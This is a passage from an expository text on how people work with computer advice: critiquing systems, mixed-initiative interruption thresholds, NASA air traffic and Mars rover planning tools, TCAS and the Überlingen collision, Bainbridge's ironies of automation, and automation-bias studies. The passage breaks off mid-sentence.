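Some of the best evidence for critiquing comes from blood banks. Before a transfusion, laboratory staff need to know whether the patient has antibodies that would attack the donor's red blood cells. To identify an antibody, they mix the patient's plasma with several samples of red cells that carry different known markers, and look for reactions. They then work mostly by elimination:

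| Sample | Markers on the cells | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | E and Fy<sup>a</sup> | Yes |
| 2 | K | No |
| 3 | Fy<sup>a</sup> | No |

Sample 2 seems to rule out an antibody against K, and sample 3 seems to rule out one against Fy<sup>a</sup>. That leaves an antibody against E, which would explain the reaction in sample 1. Real panels have more samples and many more markers, so it is easy to lose track. A person can also rule out an antibody too soon. Cells from a donor who inherited the gene for Fy<sup>a</sup> from only one parent carry less of the marker and may not react even when the antibody is present. If sample 3 came from such a donor, the patient could still have an antibody against Fy<sup>a</sup>.

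Antibody identification suits a critiquing system because a program can check each elimination without waiting for the final answer. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) tested such a system on medical technologists, who do this work. One group had the system and another had no decision support, and each solved four cases. The group with the system misidentified antibodies significantly less often. The researchers put the probability of such a difference arising by chance at less than 5 in a million.

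That figure makes luck a very unlikely explanation, although it does not measure the size of the benefit. The participants were doing their own kind of work, which makes the result more relevant than those of many laboratory studies of advice. But because the other group had no help, the experiment showed only that this critiquing system was better than nothing. To show that critiquing is better than presenting an answer, the researchers would have needed a third group that saw the program's solution first.

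Whether the person or the computer goes first probably matters. People who have already worked through a case know enough to question the computer's comments, which may protect them from automation bias. But they may also have become attached to a bad plan. Critiquing is also unlikely to save much time, because people must do all the work themselves before they get any help.

### When the criticism comes too late

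A program cannot criticise a plan until someone has made one and entered it. This is a nuisance before a routine operation, but in an emergency the doctor may already be carrying out the plan by then.

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania faced this problem with TraumAID, a program to help doctors with the initial treatment of severe injuries. It began as an expert system that produced its own plans. According to *Critiquing*, a report on the project, the researchers had already evaluated that version when they considered how to present its plans so that doctors would act on them. They decided to try an approach in which doctors told the program what they intended to do and it commented on their plans. Gertner (1994) proposed a version that would work in real time, looking for critical errors while the doctor was still developing and carrying out the plan. This could make the comments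 timely, but somebody would still have to enter the doctor's intentions during an emergency.

In the Netherlands, Johan van der Lei tried to avoid this extra work altogether. His *Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records* (1991) described HyperCritic, which commented on how family doctors treated high blood pressure. It took all its information from the records the doctors already kept on a computer, so they didn't have to enter anything extra.

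Critiquing from records was difficult because they show what a doctor did more clearly than why. A record might show that the doctor stopped a drug but not whether the drug had caused side effects or had failed to work, and a fair critic would treat these differently. Van der Lei therefore thought a critic has to reconstruct the doctor's intentions. He asked whether ordinary records contained enough information for this, or whether doctors would have to change how they kept them. If doctors had to write down their reasons, some of the extra work would return. A comment based on a recorded decision also comes after the decision. This delay matters less for high blood pressure, where the doctor can usually change the treatment at the next visit, than for a severe injury.

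### Act, ask or stay silent?

In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the computer can take the next step. The idea came from teaching. In 1970 Jaime Carbonell described SCHOLAR, a program that taught geography from a network of stored facts. It generated questions and answers from those facts, so it could both quiz students and answer their questions. In later experiments, its tutoring helped mainly by going back over the material in more depth, and letting students ask questions contributed only a little.

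SCHOLAR's students expected questions because they had sat down for a lesson, but people working on something else may not. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research set out twelve principles for this situation in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). Several are based on the assumption that the program will often guess wrongly what a person wants. It should therefore weigh the drawbacks of acting, ask questions when the answers would help, be easy to dismiss, and, when unsure, do less but do it correctly.

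Horvitz's example was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When someone opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to look at their calendar or arrange a meeting. If it acted on that estimate, it looked for a date and time in the message and filled in an appointment for the user to correct or save. If the message only suggested meeting "next week", it showed that week in the calendar and left the rest to the user.

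To decide whether to act, the program compares two possible mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that the person wants help, $c$ the cost of a needless interruption, and $m$ the cost of missing a chance to help. If the program acts, it makes a mistake only when help is unwanted, so the expected cost is $(1-p)c$. If it stays silent, the expected cost is $pm$. Acting is better when

$$(1-p)\,c < p\,m$$

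which means when $p$ is greater than

$$p^* = \frac{c}{c+m}$$

Horvitz expressed this using the values of four outcomes, which depend on whether the program acts and whether the person wants it to. Here $c$ is the difference in value between the two outcomes when help is unwanted, and $m$ is the difference when it is wanted.

Suppose a needless interruption carries a penalty of 1 and a missed chance to help carries a penalty of 4. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, so the program should act when it is more than 20% likely that the person wants help, even though it will often be wrong. If the person is concentrating on something else and the penalty for a needless interruption rises to 4, the threshold rises to 0.5. If the person is in a hurry and would lose more by doing the job by hand, the penalty for a missed chance, $m$, increases and the threshold falls.

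The program can also ask. A question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action, but less convenient than having the job done without being asked. Suppose that asking costs 0.4 whether or not the person wants help:

| Probability that help is wanted | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of asking | Expected cost of acting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.95 | Stay silent |
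| 20% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Ask |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Ask |
| 80% | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Act |

The program now has two thresholds. It should stay silent below 10%, ask between 10% and 60%, and act above 60%. The range for asking shrinks as questions become more annoying. In this example, the program should never ask once the annoyance of a question exceeds 0.8.

LookOut could ask its question through an animated character that spoke aloud and listened for answers such as "sure" or "go away". If nobody answered, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. LookOut waited longer for an answer when it was more confident that the person wanted help, or when it heard them say "hmmm".

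Horvitz also studied how long people read a message before they turned to the calendar. They took longer over longer messages, but only up to a point, so LookOut based its wait on the message's length. The same idea could apply to hospital alerts, since an alert about drugs taken at home is of little use until the pharmacist has finished checking those drugs.

### What does an interruption cost?

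The threshold is correct if the program has the right probabilities and the right values for how bad each kind of mistake is, but both are hard to obtain. LookOut came with defaults for these values, and users could change them or set the two thresholds themselves. Few people know whether failing to offer help is four times as bad as interrupting, which puts the threshold for acting at 20%, or only twice as bad, which puts it at 33%. Users can adjust the settings until the program stops irritating them, but they are less likely to notice when it should have helped and didn't.

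LookOut's probabilities could also be misleading. Horvitz first trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. If only one in ten of a user's real messages were relevant, a message that LookOut rated at 50% would have a true probability of about 10%, unless someone corrected for the difference. With a threshold of 20%, LookOut would then act when it should stay silent. It could continue to learn from its user's own email, which might have reduced the error. The Leeds program had a similar problem in hospitals where appendicitis was less common.

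Horvitz did not compare people working with and without LookOut, so the paper gives no direct evidence that the method saved them time. Its contribution was to show designers which quantities they were already guessing at. Someone who programs an alert to appear at any sign of danger has in effect set the threshold close to zero, whether or not they have considered how disruptive the interruptions are.

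In medicine, a low threshold for alerts can be reasonable. If missing a dangerous prescription is 99 times as bad as a needless alert, the threshold is 1%, and a 90% override rate is no evidence that there are too many alerts. But this calculation assumes that the harm from each interruption is fixed. If doctors learn from false alarms to dismiss alerts, each false alarm also makes the next real warning less useful.

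Suppose an alert catches 9 of 10 dangerous prescriptions but appears so often that doctors act on only 3 of the 9 warnings. A stricter rule that triggers fewer alerts might catch only 6 but prevent 5, because doctors still read the warnings. To choose between the rules, a hospital would have to measure how doctors respond to real dangers as the number of alerts changes, which the override rate alone does not capture.

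## How did air traffic controllers and mission planners work with a computer's proposals?

NASA built computer aids for air traffic controllers and for the people who planned the Mars rovers' days. The aids proposed an arrangement, let a person change part of it, and then recalculated the rest. In both jobs, decisions depended on one another, so moving one aircraft or one photograph could mean moving several others. TCAS, a collision-avoidance system, instead gives pilots advice they are supposed to follow.

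### Predicting when each aircraft will land

In the 1980s, airports handled fewer landings than they could have because controllers could not predict exactly when each aircraft would arrive, which left gaps in the line approaching the runway. A system from the 1960s had advised controllers on speeds and headings and raised the landing rate, but it also raised their workload, and they rejected it.

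NASA's new attempt was the Center-TRACON Automation System, or CTAS. In the United States, a "center" controls aircraft travelling between airports, and a TRACON controls those close to an airport. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) describes three tools, which handled successive parts of an arrival:

1. About 45 minutes before landing, the Traffic Management Advisor gave each aircraft a place in the landing order and a scheduled time.
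2. As the aircraft left its cruising altitude, the Descent Advisor suggested when to start down and how fast to fly so that it would arrive on time. It also looked up to 20 minutes ahead for conflicts with other aircraft.
3. Near the airport, the Final Approach Spacing Tool, or FAST, suggested a runway and a landing sequence. It could reschedule everyone quickly if a runway closed or a pilot had to abandon a landing.

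All this depended on predicting where each aircraft would be and when. The Descent Advisor's predictions accounted for the type of aircraft, how its operator preferred to fly it, and the local winds and temperatures.

### Three aircraft, one runway

Every aircraft leaves a turbulent wake, so the next one has to keep its distance, especially if it is much lighter. Let $e_i$ be the earliest time at which aircraft $i$ could reach the runway, and $g$ the gap it must leave behind the one before. Its landing time is then

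$$t_i = \max(e_i,\; t_{i-1} + g)$$

Suppose aircraft A and C are heavy and B is light. A could land at 0 seconds, B at 30 and C at 60. A light aircraft must land at least 180 seconds after a heavy one, a heavy aircraft at least 90 seconds after another heavy one, and any aircraft at least 60 seconds after a light one. These gaps are invented, but real rules have a similar pattern.

| Landing order | Landing times in seconds | Total delay |
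|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0, 180, 240 | 330 seconds |
| A, C, B | 0, 90, 270 | 270 seconds |
| B, A, C | 30, 90, 180 | 210 seconds |

First come, first served is the worst of these landing orders, because B has to wait for A's wake to clear. Letting B land first saves two minutes in total, although A has to wait 90 seconds for an aircraft that was behind it. A second runway would help much more. If B used it and the runways didn't interfere with each other, A could land at 0 seconds, B at 30 and C at 90, for a total delay of 30 seconds. This is why FAST suggested runways as well as an order.

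A controller can work out the order for three arriving aircraft mentally. In a rush, dozens of aircraft arrive from several directions, each controller sees only part of the traffic, and the best order may depend on aircraft that someone else is handling.

### Advice in the corner of a radar label

NASA tested a "passive" version of the Final Approach Spacing Tool (FAST), which suggested only runways and landing order. An "active" version would also have suggested speeds and turns. Lee and Sanford (1998) explain in *The Passive Final Approach Spacing Tool (pFAST) Human Factors Operational Assessment* that the passive version's advice appeared on a line of each aircraft's existing label on the controller's radar screen. For example, "4 17L" meant that the aircraft should be fourth to land on runway 17 Left.

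The program showed its proposed runway only if it differed from the usual one. The controller accepted or rejected the proposal with a keyboard entry. If the controller entered a different runway, the program updated the sequence to match. After accepting the advice, the controller still had to radio instructions to the pilot. The National Research Council thought this helped prevent complacency, because controllers are more likely to think about an instruction if they have to speak it than if they press a button to send it.

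COMPAS, a German system used in Frankfurt from 1991, displayed one of four letters beside each aircraft. The letters meant speed up by as much as two minutes, do nothing, delay by as much as four minutes, or hold for longer. The controller decided how to gain or lose the time.

### The trial at Dallas/Fort Worth

In 1996, controllers at Dallas/Fort Worth used passive FAST with live traffic during 25 busy periods over six months. Researchers also observed 12 busy periods without it. According to the National Research Council, traffic flow improved by 13%.

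The controllers did not find the work noticeably harder, whereas extra workload had caused the 1960s system to fail. They rated the tool's acceptability 7.8 out of 10 on average. Their main complaint was about the landing sequence, including advice that let one aircraft overtake another, as B does in the example above. Lee and Sanford point out that controllers judged a sequence by the traffic they could see, while the program also accounted for traffic elsewhere. Some of the disputed advice may have been good. The controllers mostly followed the advice even when they doubted it.

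Observers noticed that controllers discussed runway assignments more often with the tool, averaging 8.6 times per busy period compared with 2.5 without it. The controllers did not report this change. They also had half as many "point-outs" with the tool, in which a controller arranges to take an aircraft through a colleague's airspace. Some of the extra discussion probably came from being in a trial and might have faded as the tool became familiar.

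The 13% gain is encouraging but imprecise, because researchers could not control the traffic and the weather was more uniform when FAST was in use. Almost all the participants belonged to a team that had spent years helping to develop FAST, so they understood its advice better than most controllers would. Their colleagues at the same facility knew so little about it that they sometimes blamed it for faults that occurred while it was off.

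The National Research Council also worried that, over time, controllers who relied on the advice might lose the skill of choosing manoeuvres themselves. Because the tool was meant to fit more aircraft into the same airspace, a failure could leave controllers who were out of practice with more traffic to sort out. Such tools were too new for anyone to know whether this would happen.

### Which tools did controllers keep?

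| Tool | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Traffic Management Advisor | In use at six centers by the end of 2001 |
| Descent Advisor | Tested with live traffic, but left out of the first national programme |
| Passive FAST | Planned for six TRACONs; work stopped in September 2001 |
| Active FAST | Still in development in 1998; also left out of the first national programme |

The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Free Flight Phase 1 Technologies* (2001) called passive FAST the most difficult and disappointing project in the national programme run by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA and the FAA had written the software for Dallas/Fort Worth, and it did not adapt easily to the runways, restrictions and local procedures of other airports. Each new airport required substantial reprogramming. The estimated size of the CTAS software doubled in 18 months to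 almost 1.7 million lines. The Leeds diagnosis program had also worked best where its designers built it, but hospitals could install it unchanged.

Controllers objected too. AIN's *Free flight's fast slows down* reported their complaint that the tool could not automatically handle major route changes during thunderstorms, when they presumably needed help most. Use of the tools was optional, and the FAA had to negotiate changes in technology with the controllers' union. The Office of Inspector General concluded that controllers "essentially have veto power". They could reject a tool collectively as well as ignore individual pieces of advice, and a landing sequence is little use if only some controllers follow it. Still, the FAA seems to have given up on it mainly because the agency could not get the tool working elsewhere at a reasonable cost.

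After stopping work, the FAA considered keeping the runway suggestions and dropping the sequence, which controllers in Dallas had disliked. It later returned to sequencing. *NASA-developed air traffic management tool deployed* (Harrington, 2015) describes Terminal Sequencing and Spacing, a newer NASA program that the FAA was introducing.

The FAA argued that these tools did not need the formal certification it required for systems that control traffic, because they were "advisory" and a controller could always ignore them. The Office of Inspector General replied that the distinction between advising and controlling would blur as controllers came to depend on the tools to keep aircraft apart. This is a good objection, because a controller's right to reject advice is a poor substitute for testing the tools if the controller rarely has time to check the advice.

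### Planning a day on Mars

The planners of the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in January 2004, had more time, though not a lot. A signal takes between 6 and 44 minutes to travel to Mars and back, so nobody could drive the rovers with a joystick. Each rover sent its data to Earth in the Martian afternoon, and a team there had until the next morning to write the rover's instructions.

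Scientists deliberately requested more observations than a rover could make, so that none of its time or energy would go to waste. A planner then used MAPGEN to choose among the requests and arrange them into a day's plan that obeyed the safety rules. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes the system in detail. MAPGEN was a mixed-initiative system, although it did not interrupt planners with questions. It enforced rules in the background and built plans on request.

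MAPGEN did not store a plan simply as a list of times. It kept track of the range of times at which each activity could start without breaking a rule. Suppose a rover has to take three pictures of the sky between 10:00 and 14:00, in order and at least 30 minutes apart. The plan puts them at 10:00, 11:00 and 12:00. If the planner drags the second picture later:

- It can go no further than 13:30, because the third picture needs to start 30 minutes later and no later than 14:00.
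- If the planner drops it at 11:45, the third picture has to move to at least 12:15. MAPGEN moves it there and leaves the first picture alone.

When a rule required a change, the program tried to change the person's plan as little as possible. It also kept track of which of two incompatible activities, such as driving and moving the arm, came first. If the planner dragged one towards the other, it pushed the other along, unless the planner chose a special move that let them swap places.

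*A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations* (Barrett, Bass and colleagues, 2009) describes how planners managed a Mars rover's energy. A simulation calculated how much power the rover would have throughout the day and displayed it as a graph below the plan. If the power fell too low, the planner shortened or deleted observations until the level was acceptable.

### Why planners avoided the "plan all" button

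MAPGEN could also build the whole plan itself. When a planner pressed "plan all", the program fit in nearly as many observations as possible, but planners rarely used this option.

The planner had to present the plan at a meeting of scientists and engineers, defend it and sign off on it. Early tests showed that people could not analyse a complete automatic plan in the time available. The plans had no obvious structure, so it was hard to explain why anything was where it was. The program also did not account for everything that made a plan good. For instance, scientists had preferences about which observations to cut first, and engineers wanted a plan that would be easy to turn into commands.

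Planners preferred to select a few observations, ask MAPGEN to fit them in, look at the result and then add more. They could also choose a rough time for a single observation and let the program find the nearest time that worked. According to Bresina and colleagues, adding observations in groups led to much the same plan as pressing "plan all", but people understood the plan because they had watched it being built. They also had a usable plan at almost any moment, which helps when there is a deadline.

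The program was already good at the part of the task it could represent, but someone had to answer for the plan, and a person couldn't do that without understanding it. Fitts and Licklider had given different reasons for human control.

### What did MAPGEN achieve?

SpaceNews quoted Ari Jónsson, one of MAPGEN's developers, as saying that the program made planning less complex and enforced the mission's rules uniformly for both rovers. This is plausible, because checking the rules by hand would have taken much of the available time. But it is a developer's opinion, and it does not show how much more science the rovers did. The better evidence is that planners relied on MAPGEN for years, on a mission that was supposed to last 90 Martian days.

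The mission planners also had complaints, mainly that MAPGEN did not explain its results well. If an observation would not fit, the program could list the rules that together ruled it out, but the list might contain hundreds of them. During planning, only the developers used these lists, and they did so to find faults in the software. The lists contained too much detail for anyone to find the reason in time, a different problem from that of MYCIN, whose explanations had left out the medical reasons behind a rule. Bresina and colleagues later found ways to shorten typical lists to about a tenth of their length.

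Planners could not tell MAPGEN their preferences. They could require a measurement between 10:00 and 15:00, but could not say that noon would be best. They also could not freeze part of a plan, or break a rule temporarily while rearranging it. MAPGEN kept the plan valid at all times, whereas people often pass through an invalid plan on the way to a better one.

Aghevli, Bachmann and colleagues (2006) found in *Planning Applications for Three Mars Missions with Ensemble* that it could be "very disconcerting" when activities in a plan jumped around for no apparent reason, even to correct a violation. They therefore made the software for later missions close to a critiquing system. It let people put activities almost anywhere, listed the rules they had broken, and repaired the plan only if they pressed "Fix Violations". It then highlighted everything it had moved, and people could undo the changes.

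After months of experience, the rover team knew what a typical day looked like, so it began each plan with an outline in an Excel spreadsheet, which often took less than 15 minutes. Planning one day's activities had originally taken up to four hours. With the outline, the team could often plan as many as three days in under 45 minutes. Barrett and colleagues report that by 2009 people mostly used MAPGEN to inspect the plan and make small changes. Planners formally had the final say over the whole plan, but large changes, such as moving an observation to another day, were so awkward to make in the software that scientists rarely asked for them.

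### Advice that pilots must follow

TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, is for emergencies in which a controller has failed to keep two aircraft apart. It works independently of the ground by exchanging radio signals with nearby aircraft. From their distance $r$ and closing speed $v$, it estimates the time left before they meet:

$$\tau = \frac{r}{v}$$

Two aircraft 7 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots will reach their closest point in 35 seconds. At cruising altitude, TCAS first warns the crew about 48 seconds before the closest approach. At about 35 seconds, it gives an order such as "climb, climb". If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

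TCAS is only at about level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, because the computer selects an action but leaves the pilot to carry it out. Passive FAST was at most one level lower. But the scale describes what the machine can do and leaves out what the rules require of the person. Controllers could ignore FAST whenever they liked, whereas pilots today must follow TCAS unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

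The rules were less clear in July 2002. Late in the evening of 1 July, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Zurich control centre was responsible for that airspace, and one controller there was working at two desks while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual collision warning on his screen. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him.

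| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report that they are descending because of TCAS, but the controller does not take this in |
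| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at about 34,900 feet |

The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was instructing them to climb, and another pilot answered that the controller was guiding them down. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller and the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The crew had reasons to follow the controller rather than TCAS. German accident investigators reported in 2004 that the international rules, the manufacturer's guidance and the airlines' instructions were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection and TCAS as an additional aid. The TCAS order to climb also came just as the crew had started to descend, so obeying it meant reversing a manoeuvre that a controller had told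 them to hurry. A similar conflict had arisen over Japan in January 2001, when a crew followed a controller instead of TCAS and two airliners narrowly missed each other.

The controller's order might well have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, and TCAS's advice would probably have worked if both crews had followed it, but combining the two was dangerous. Rejecting a runway proposed by FAST causes a controller some inconvenience, and the program can recalculate. A pilot who rejects TCAS's advice moves into the path of another crew that is relying on it, with no time to resolve the conflict.

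In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization therefore made it explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller says otherwise, and that once they report doing so, the controller must not try to change their path. Engineers also revised the software to better detect when one aircraft is not complying and reverse its advice to the other. Some Airbus airliners can now fly the manoeuvre automatically, although the pilots can still take over.

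### Billings's principles

In 1991, Charles Billings, a physician who worked on aviation safety at NASA, published an approach to aircraft automation that he called human-centred automation. He later extended it to air traffic control. He reasoned that pilots are responsible for the safety of their flights and controllers for keeping aircraft apart, so both must remain in command. To do so, they must be involved in what is happening and informed about it. They must also be able to monitor the automation, so it must be predictable. The automation should monitor them too, and the people and the automation should each have information about the others' intended actions.

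The National Research Council used the same term mainly for a way of developing systems, in which designers automate tasks to make up for human weaknesses, involve the users and test with people in the loop. CTAS and MAPGEN did well by that standard. Billings's principles concern the finished system and are harder to satisfy:

| Principle | Passive FAST | MAPGEN | TCAS in 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
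| People are in command | Yes | Yes | Unclear when the controller disagreed |
| People are involved | Yes, they give every instruction | Yes, if they build the plan in stages | Yes, but only in carrying out the manoeuvre |
| People are informed and can monitor the automation | They see the advice, but not the traffic behind it | They see the plan, but often not why something won't fit | Crews see the advice; controllers do not |
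| The automation is predictable | Mostly, though some sequences surprised controllers | Less than planners wanted | Yes, if both crews comply |
| The automation monitors people | It adjusts to the runway they enter | It checks their changes against the rules | It notices a poor response, but reversed its advice too rarely |
| Each side knows the other's intentions | Partly, through keyboard entries | Partly, since planners cannot state preferences | The two TCAS units do; the controller does not |

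TCAS fits the first principle worst, and the fit has been even poorer since 2003 because pilots have less freedom to decide. Yet the new rule is almost certainly safer. Billings assumes that a responsible person can use command well, which is doubtful with 35 seconds left and another crew depending on the decision. The last principle is more useful for understanding Überlingen. The controller did not know what TCAS had advised the crews to do, and TCAS had no information about the controller's instructions to the Tupolev. The 2003 rule settles which instruction pilots follow in such a conflict, but it doesn't give the controller or TCAS the missing information. Aircraft can send TCAS advice to the ground automatically, and some control centres in Europe display it, but elsewhere controllers usually learn of it only when a pilot finds time to tell them.

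## Do people use good advice and catch bad advice?

Pilots have to obey TCAS, but most of the other machines described so far left a person free to reject their advice. The designers assumed that this person would usually accept good advice and reject bad advice. But people may follow bad advice, or miss a problem because the machine did not report it, which is called automation bias. They may also reject good advice, in which case giving them the final say makes the result worse.

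### How often should a person override the machine?

Suppose a machine is right 90% of the time, and a person working alone is right 80% of the time. The machine gives its answer first and the person then decides. Let $c$ be the share of the machine's errors that the person corrects, and $m$ the share of its correct answers that the person replaces with wrong ones. Together they are right with a frequency of

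$$A = 0.9\,(1-m) + 0.1\,c$$

This is better than the machine's 90% only if $0.1c$ is greater than $0.9m$, which means

$$c > 9m$$

The person has to be more than nine times as likely to correct an error as to spoil a correct answer, because there are nine times as many correct answers to spoil. Over 1,000 cases, the machine makes 100 errors, and the results might look like this:

| When the person overrides the machine | Errors corrected, out of 100 | Correct answers spoiled, out of 900 | Final accuracy |
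|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Whenever they disagree | 80 | 180 | 80% |
| When fairly sure | 50 | 45 | 90.5% |
| Only when very sure | 30 | 9 | 92.1% |

The second row assumes that the questions are yes-or-no and that the person is just as likely to be wrong whether the machine is right or wrong. The two then disagree in 260 cases, and the machine is right in 180 of them. If the person overrules the machine every time they disagree, the results are the same as without the machine. The last two rows use invented figures, but they show that a less accurate person can still improve on the machine's results by overruling it in the right cases. A person who changes more than 11% of the machine's correct answers to wrong ones will lower accuracy, even if they correct all its errors.

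Cases that are hard for the machine are often hard for the person too, which lowers $c$, but the person may also have information the machine lacks, which raises it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

People learn which disagreements to trust mainly through practice, and automation can take that practice away. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made this argument about industrial plants where a computer runs the process and an operator steps in when something goes wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, reasoned roughly as follows:

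1. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate. The operator gets the remaining tasks, mainly watching the automation and taking over if it fails.
2. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments. Someone out of practice overshoots, waits to see what happened, and corrects again.
3. It also requires knowledge of the plant. People learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and they most easily remember what they use often.
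4. The operator needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has to step in suddenly has no time to do so.
5. The operator may not notice the failure at all. Even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can watch it for them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks.
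6. An operator usually takes over because something is wrong, so the job is harder than normal and calls for more skill than normal.

Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get to practise on the real process. She also suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

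Bainbridge also raised a question that applies to advice: if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, how can a person tell whether a particular decision is right? She thought the operator could judge only whether the decision seemed acceptable, and called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". That is too strong as a general rule, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. A controller can see that two aircraft are getting too close without being able to work out the best landing order. But the difficulty is real when the only way to check the answer is to solve the whole problem again.

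Her remedies included letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them a simulator. If people had to check the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by a method and at a speed that people could follow, even if another method was more efficient. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

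Bainbridge drew on earlier studies and ran no experiment, so her paper does not show how quickly skills fade or how much that matters. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to stay through the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Running it manually would have kept them in practice. Barshi (2024), a NASA researcher, wrote in *In, On, and Out of the Loop* that pilots and controllers still struggle to switch in time from supervising automation to controlling it. He advised them to maintain "proper paranoia" about even very reliable machines.

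### Technicians who fetched data for a program

An adviser leaves every decision to the person, but Woods (1985) argued in *Cognitive Technologies* that whether this avoids Bainbridge's problem depends on what else the person does. In a typical expert system of the time, the program asked for data, the user got it, and the program produced a solution for the user to accept or reject. MYCIN worked much like this. The user had two jobs, gathering data and filtering out bad solutions, and Woods pointed out that very little was known about how well people did the second.

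Woods also thought that users might have the authority to reject a solution in principle but not in practice. If someone gets into serious trouble for overriding a program that turns out to be right, they may accept everything it proposes. Others may protect themselves by finding reasons to reject everything. He quoted a complaint about programs that lay out electronic circuits. The program would do the whole job except for five wires and leave those to the engineer, who didn't know the reasons for its layout and had to rethink the problem from the beginning.

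Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, followed technicians with different amounts of experience step by step as they used an expert system to find faults in electromechanical equipment. The system was supposed to direct the diagnosis while the technician made the observations and entered the results.

The work often departed from this plan. Some instructions left out details, so the technician had to guess what the program's designers had meant. Sometimes a technician made a mistake that misdirected the diagnosis, or the equipment was in a condition the designers had not anticipated. Technicians who passively followed the program spent more time on unproductive paths and reached more dead ends than those who took an active part. Technicians therefore needed much of the knowledge the program was meant to supply in order to get good results from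 it.

The technicians chose how active to be, and the active ones may have been better at the job to begin with. The study is more convincing about why the program needed an active partner than about whether a passive technician would improve by becoming more active.

### A poor route through a storm

An experiment on airline pilots separated the effect of the advice from the ability of the person receiving it. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 pilots four cases in which bad weather lay ahead and asked them what the aircraft should do. They assigned the pilots at random to three versions of a planning program, ten to each:

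- In the first, pilots drew their own routes on a map, and the computer calculated the fuel and flying time.
- In the second, they could also ask the computer for the shortest route that met certain limits, such as no more than light turbulence.
- In the third, they had both tools, but the computer also displayed a suggested route at the start.

| Choice | Drawing only | Suggestion on request | Automatic suggestion |
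|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: the computer's route, which was reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 2: north of the storm, which saved time and fuel | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Case 3: the computer's first suggestion, which was poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 4: north of the storm, which was quicker but arguably riskier | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In case 2, the suggestions helped. The southern route looked attractive because the storm was smaller on that side, but it had headwinds, took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the pilots who had to draw their own routes never looked at the winds.

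The researchers chose case 3, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, because the program handled it badly. It treated the weather forecast as certain, so it suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that might well grow together. The program automatically showed this route to ten pilots, and four of them chose it, compared with one of the ten who had only the drawing tool. With such small groups, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 30% of the time. The evidence that suggestions influenced pilots is much stronger in case 1, but the computer's route was acceptable in that case.

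The pilots in case 3 considered alternatives to the computer's suggestions. Nine of the ten who received automatic suggestions worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of those who could only draw routes. Several considered a western route, rejected it because it had moderate turbulence towards the end, and then returned to the computer's eastern route without examining it as critically. One told the researchers afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

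Drawing a route leg by leg made pilots look closely at the storm and consider what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Pilots who started with a finished route tended to check it on a map of the whole country, where it looked fine. But some pilots who drew their own routes still chose badly. One came up with the poor eastern route without any help, and another flew so far around the storm that he used 24% more fuel than the sensible western route needed. Layton and colleagues concluded that keeping people involved was too simple a rule. They suggested having the computer show the best route on each side of the storm so that the pilot would have to compare them, but they had not tested this.

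A later paper, *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, combined the results from these pilots with results from 27 airline dispatchers. It reports that an early suggestion can affect how people assess the situation as well as which solution they choose. This supports having the person plan first, as critiquing systems do.

### When the gauges were right and the computer was wrong

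*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without an imperfect aid. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They had to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and several gauges, and press the right button when the aircraft passed a certain point or a gauge went into the red. Half had a computer that told them when to press a button. The researchers warned these students that the computer was not completely reliable, but that the map and gauges always were.

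The computer failed to report 6 of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another 6. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives these results:

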